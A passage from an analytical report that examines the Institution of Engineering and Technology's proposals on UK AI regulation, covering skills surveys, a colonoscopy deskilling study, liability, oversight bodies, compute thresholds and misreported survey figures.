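The rules do not mention AI, but they require members to observe the profession's current ethical principles, which now mention it. The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026) asks engineers to consider fully, as far as is reasonably practicable, the risks and ethical implications of fast-moving technologies "such as artificial intelligence". It also tells them to work only within their current competence or under competent supervision. The Statement describes its contents as principles rather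 than rules, so it is unclear how a disciplinary panel would decide whether a member had considered AI's risks enough.

### How many engineers have the skills

The IET reported in *AI regulation*, its 2023 response to the government's plans for regulating AI, that 50 per cent of engineering employers who saw AI as important to growth lacked the skills to take advantage of it. The figure comes from the IET's *skills for a digital future 2023 survey*, for which YouGov questioned 1,235 respondents between 27 September and 30 October 2022. It applies only to employers who already valued AI, not to all engineering employers. The fieldwork also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many employers would probably now understand "AI skills" differently.

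The IET's 2025 survey, *UK Engineering and Technology Skills*, is more recent but less specific to AI. In it, 38 per cent of employers named automation among the most important digital skills for growth over the next five years, level with cyber security. The IET noted in its healthcare evidence that automation was also the most common skills gap, named by 30 per cent. Automation includes conventional robots and control systems, so the difference between this figure and the earlier 50 per cent does not show that the AI skills gap has shrunk. Employers' judgements are also an uncertain guide. EngineeringUK reported in *The IET publishes results of engineering and technology skills survey* (2025) that 61 per cent considered the workforce fit for purpose, while 76 per cent struggled to recruit for certain skills. In September 2026 the IET's *UK skills surveys* page still featured the 2025 survey,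 with no newer edition.

None of these questions measured whether anyone could safely assess an AI system. An employer with plenty of people who can build a model may still have nobody who can judge whether it should be used in a shutdown system.

The IET's main remedy is public funding for short courses, which institutions such as the Open University could teach and update as the technology changes. It also wants the government to help with more intensive retraining, for example by paying the fees for master's degrees in AI. Courses could give safety engineers and data scientists a working knowledge of each other's fields. But half the employers in the 2025 survey named lack of time as a barrier to retraining, and paying fees does not give engineers more time. A course is also not enough to make someone competent. HSE's *Why is competence important?* stresses that people also need to consolidate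 their knowledge through practice.

### Whether AI erodes skill

Using AI may also take away practice that people already had. In its 2026 healthcare evidence, the IET warned that endoscopists had "a 20% drop in detection rate" once they lost access to an AI system. The source is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to spot bowel polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

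Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The absolute fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and the relative fall was about 21 per cent of the earlier rate. The IET's figure is roughly right as a relative fall, but the IET does not label it as one, so a reader could take it to mean 20 percentage points.

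The IET also misdescribes the comparison, because the doctors had not lost the AI. After introducing it, the centres used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI while they were still using it on other days.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI. Assigning colonoscopies by date does not rule this out, because the same doctors worked with and without AI. A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and compare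 doctors' unaided work there with that of doctors at centres still waiting for it.

Employers can act without waiting for that trial. The 2007 guidance already lists lack of practice as a cause of declining competence and recommends that managers look for the decline and correct it. A hospital could track each doctor's detection rate without AI and schedule enough unaided work to maintain it. A plant that relies on AI could check and maintain its operators' skills through regular drills in which they run the process themselves.

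## What the IET has asked government to do about AI

Only Parliament and the government can give regulators new duties or settle who pays when an AI system hurts somebody, and the IET has been asking them to do both since 2022. In 2017, UKCRC, a panel of computing researchers that the IET co-sponsored at the time, gave Parliament some of the safety reasoning behind those requests.

In 2017 a House of Lords committee asked whether AI should be regulated. The UKCRC panel argued in its *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* that machine learning weakens the evidence regulators use besides testing, which pushes them back towards the exhaustive testing that safety engineers had widely rejected. UKCRC had no solution and called the problem a topic of active research.

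The panel wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the algorithms, and to commission studies of how to keep the rules consistent across power networks, healthcare and transport. It also asked whether the operators of a driverless vehicle, or the engineers who coded and tested it, would share the blame for a collision. UKCRC said its views were not necessarily those of the IET or BCS, but the IET raises the same two problems, inconsistent regulation and uncertain liability, in its own submissions.

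### A duty, an overseer and clearer liability

The IET made its main proposal in November 2022 in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) inquiry*, its evidence to a House of Commons inquiry. It argued that Britain had little legislation on AI and that it was unclear how laws written for conventional systems applied to AI.

The petrol tank example shows the gap in liability. If an operator ignores an alarm and the tank overflows, an injured neighbour can sue for negligence. If an AI controller overfills the tank while the operator supervises it properly, the operator has done nothing wrong. The neighbour must then show that someone else was careless, perhaps the site's owner or the company that trained the model, using evidence that those parties hold. The IET asked for legislation to make responsibility clear but did not say who should bear it. Making the owner liable without proof of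 fault would compensate the neighbour quickly, while making the developer liable would put the cost on the company best placed to fix the model.

The IET also wanted a regulatory oversight body to coordinate guidance on good practice and punish misuse. One option was to set it up inside HSE, which the IET praised for its impartiality and credibility. The guidance could take the form of British Standards or HSE Approved Codes of Practice, with the ten pillars as a starting point. The IET described both as useful benchmarks that are not legally binding, but the codes have more legal force than this suggests. If HSE prosecutes a company that ignored the relevant part of an Approved Code, the company has to show that it complied with the law in some other way.

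Some of the supporting evidence was weak. The IET concluded that Britain needed more legislation and better guidance, citing the United Arab Emirates, which appointed an AI minister in 2017 and where AI was forecast to contribute 13.6 per cent of GDP by 2030. That forecast does not show that legislation would cause growth. The IET used the example again in 2024, in submissions to the EU and the House of Lords.

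In March 2023 the government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply general principles to AI. The IET replied in June that regulators would take the principles seriously only if they had a statutory duty to implement them, and that it could foresee no equivalent alternative. The IET would allow exemptions for sectors that had already shown careful use of AI. It also warned that separate regulators might issue contradictory guidance and that some industries might have no obvious regulator.

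A contradiction of this kind could arise over the camera that watches the tank. A safety assessor would want the owner to keep every image used in training, so that others can check the evidence later. A data protection regulator might want any images that show workers deleted as soon as possible. The IET was right to ask for both a statutory duty and a coordinating body. The duty would make both regulators act, but they might still disagree. The coordinating body could help them resolve that, though it could do little about a regulator that ignored AI.

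The proposal is much less clear about sanctions. The IET did not define misuse or explain what the new body could do that existing regulators could not. HSE can already prosecute an employer whose AI-controlled valve endangers workers, so if a second body could also impose sanctions, the two would need rules about which acts first. HSE is also an odd place to put some of the work, because the IET has since argued that AI risk assessment should cover financial, societal and reputational harm as well as physical harm, and a workplace safety regulator has no special knowledge of matters such as unfair lending decisions.

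### What the government did instead

The government replied to the white paper consultation in February 2024. It left the principles to existing regulators and declined to impose the duty immediately, because it considered a non-statutory approach easier to adapt. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to whose inquiry the IET had written, reached a similar view that May. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published at the end of the inquiry, the committee called regulation by sector the right approach.

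Britain still had no general AI law at the start of December 2026. The government's legislative programme that May contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Existing laws on matters such as data protection, product safety and employment continued to apply. However, a government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) warned against assuming they would always be enough.

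Parliament has meanwhile moved closer to the IET's position. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with power to enforce the rules, as reported in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examines several problems, including uncertain legal liability, which the IET had raised in 2022. The government's response on 20 November again stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a national law. He hopes to reach agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on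 AI regulation* (2026), and the government has set no timetable for a bill.

The government may gain narrower powers sooner. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

That addition addresses a problem the IET's proposals barely touch. The IET wrote mainly about organisations that use AI in a particular industry, where a regulator can inspect the site. By late 2026 MPs were also worried about what happens inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability among the gaps in British safeguards, as the IET had argued, but also says there is no statutory access to models, no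 controls on how developers use AI internally and no power to stop a dangerous system. A duty on Ofgem, the energy regulator, or on HSE would not fill those gaps, because a developer can train and use a model for months before it reaches a power station or a factory.

### Why the IET rejected computing power as a test

The white paper consultation also asked about foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. It asked whether the government could govern them by measuring the computing power behind them. The IET said no, because newer models were becoming more efficient and so the threshold would keep moving.

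The EU took the opposite course. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. It can argue against this classification, and the European Commission can adjust the threshold or apply the classification to a model below it.

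An example with invented figures shows how far the IET's objection applies. Suppose a certain level of ability took 4 × 10^25 operations to reach in 2023, and the number needed halves every year. A developer could reach that level with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 5 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold. But a developer that still used 4 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have a far more capable model, one that would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 2023, and it would still be above the threshold.

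A fixed threshold therefore continues to cover the largest new models but gradually stops covering new models that are as capable as the earlier ones. That is a serious flaw if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less computation to produce. It matters less if the aim is to examine each new advance before anyone knows what it can do. A training threshold can also miss abilities that a model gains after training, for example when a company lets it use more computation on each answer.

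Defenders of thresholds value them as a first filter. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. British safety law already applies a similar filter to petrol sites. A site that stores 25,000 tonnes of petrol must send the authorities a detailed safety report, while a filling station does not have to. Inspectors can use the tonnage to decide where to look first, even though it doesn't show how well anyone runs the site. The IET's objection is a good reason to revise a computing threshold regularly and combine it with tests of ability, but not to reject it altogether.

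The IET preferred transparency, and wanted developers to explain the limitations of large language models (LLMs) prominently and to say more about their training data, partly because companies that use the models could face intellectual property claims. Both measures would help users, but a regulator could not use either to decide which of many models to examine first. When the EU consulted on general-purpose AI in 2024, the IET supported bringing these models under the Act and called for constant review of the rules, but it did not repeat its objection to computing thresholds.

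### Assessing the finished product

*The Institution of Engineering and Technology’s position statement on AI* is undated, but its mention of manifesto pledges on data centres suggests that it dates from the 2024 general election or later. In it, the IET repeated its call for a statutory duty and an oversight body. It also complained that standards recommend how companies should develop an AI product and hand it over to users, but few cover how to assess whether the finished product is safe and does its job.

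Two firms could follow the same development standard and sell tank cameras of very different quality. Their certificates would show that both firms had kept records and reviewed their data, but not how often each camera misses a full tank in fog. A product standard could specify the weather, lighting and number of trials for tests, and set a pass mark. Buyers could then compare the two cameras, and an assessor would not have to rely on the maker's own choice of tests.

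The IET also wrote that developers should prove that a product "has no unintended consequences". No standard could guarantee this, because nobody can test every situation. In its response to a government consultation that closed in January 2026, the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that some regulators already seem to want evidence of how a system will behave in every scenario. It said such evidence is mathematically unachievable for certain learning systems, and that demanding it can force designers to limit what a system does or bring back slow, expensive human approval. A workable standard would set an acceptable rate of failure under stated conditions, as the safety integrity levels do, and require evidence about the design where testing is not enough.

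To pay for such standards, the IET suggested moving public money away from LLMs, which it thought needed "a high input with little return". That description of the technology is now out of date. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The letter said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The IET could still be right that Britain would gain more from safety standards than from subsidising a rival model. But better models make assessment standards more urgent, so the IET can argue for funding them without claiming that LLMs are a poor investment.

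### One overseer or several

The IET's proposals became harder to reconcile after the position statement. In 2025 Ofgem proposed a technical sandbox, where companies could test AI for the energy system without affecting the real grid. The IET supported the idea, with Ofgem in charge. Its main condition was that the sandbox have an accurate digital model of the energy system, built on representative data and checked against the real system over time. Otherwise an AI controller might pass every test on a model that did not match the real grid. The IET did not mention a statutory duty or a new oversight body.

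In its 2026 healthcare evidence, the IET asked for an oversight body and suggested the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. This body would assess whether each technology is useful, usable and of value to the health system, as well as safe and effective, whereas the body the IET proposed in 2022 would coordinate guidance and punish misuse across the economy. The IET did not explain how the healthcare role would fit with that of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which already judges whether treatments and technologies are worth their cost to the NHS.

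The IET may still have wanted a central overseer when it named sector regulators in these responses, since each request covered only one sector. Ofgem had asked about energy, and the MHRA's call for evidence concerned healthcare, according to the trade association techUK (2026). However, the IET ended its healthcare evidence by supporting the government's "pro innovation yet safety focused" policy, which could suggest that it had come round to the government's approach.

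*AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation by the government's technology department, DSIT, had a wider scope and is a better test of whether the IET's position had changed. It asked for views on a programme in which companies could test AI under modified regulations. The IET again wanted central control, this time in the Cabinet Office, because departments were building separate sandboxes that might duplicate one another or miss problems that cross sectors. It also wanted Parliament to scrutinise any decision to modify or switch off a regulation. It did not repeat its calls for the statutory duty or the sanctions, but probably more because the questions were narrower than because its opinion had changed.

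HSE's role in the IET's proposals has changed more clearly. In 2022 and 2023 the IET recommended HSE as a possible host for the overseer. In its Growth Lab response, it complained that HSE had not recognised any good practice for AI and autonomous systems or approved a code. Without such a benchmark, a developer could leave a sandbox with excellent test results and still not know whether it had met its legal duties. The IET argued that industry would not get the full value of a regulatory sandbox until HSE said what good practice was.

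That request is narrower than a call for a new overseer, and probably more useful to an engineer who has to approve an AI component. HSE could recognise good practice for a few well-understood uses under its existing powers, without waiting for an AI bill. Deciding what to recognise is difficult while the technical requirements are still in draft.

In *Use of AI in government*, the IET advised government departments that use AI to consider complying with the EU's AI Act while Britain has no equivalent, because the Act gives a strong basis for using AI in high-risk cases. It also asked for an oversight body with experts from industry, academia and social science. That mix would be better suited than HSE's staff alone to the broad definition of harm the IET favours.

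### What the public survey can support

The IET often argues for regulation on the grounds that the public needs to trust AI. Its evidence about public opinion comes largely from one survey, which it released shortly before world leaders met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. According to the IET's *Artificial Intelligence behind three times more daily tasks than we think*, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 2,008 UK consumers online between 16 and 18 October. It found that 51 per cent felt nervous about the future of AI and 36 per cent thought the government needed to do more to regulate it.

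The second figure shows modest support for new law. The other 64 per cent may not all have opposed regulation, since the IET's announcement omits the question's wording and the other possible answers. Several of the more alarming numbers apply only to people who said they were nervous. For example, 38 per cent of that group feared that AI would become autonomous and out of control, which is about 19 per cent of the whole sample.

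Gopichand Katragadda, then the IET's president, used the results to call for firm rules on which data companies may use to train AI. Such rules might reduce bias, but they would do little about the most common reason respondents gave for being nervous, which was that they did not know who controls AI (42 per cent of those who were nervous).

A random sample of 2,008 people would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. An online panel can be less accurate, because it reaches only people who use the internet and have agreed to take surveys. Britain's official statistics office, the ONS, surveyed adults between 26 July and 1 October 2023, just before the IET's poll. It found that 55 per cent of people aged 70 and over could hardly ever or never recognise when they were using AI. This supports the IET's point that people overlook the AI around them, but suggests that an online panel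 could miss many of those who notice it least.

The IET later misreported its own survey. In the 2023 results, 29 per cent of the public wished there was more information about how AI works and how to use it. The IET's *Written evidence (ACT0015)* to the House of Lords, dated 15 October 2024, attributed the same figure to "engineering employers". The IET repeated the mistake in its 2025 energy response and again in its Growth Lab response.

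In those submissions, the IET was questioning whether industry is ready to use AI safely. A lack of information among employers would support that doubt, whereas consumers' desire for more information is a reason for clearer public explanations. The IET's surveys of employers' skills were better evidence for its argument, and it cited one of them in the same submission to the Lords.
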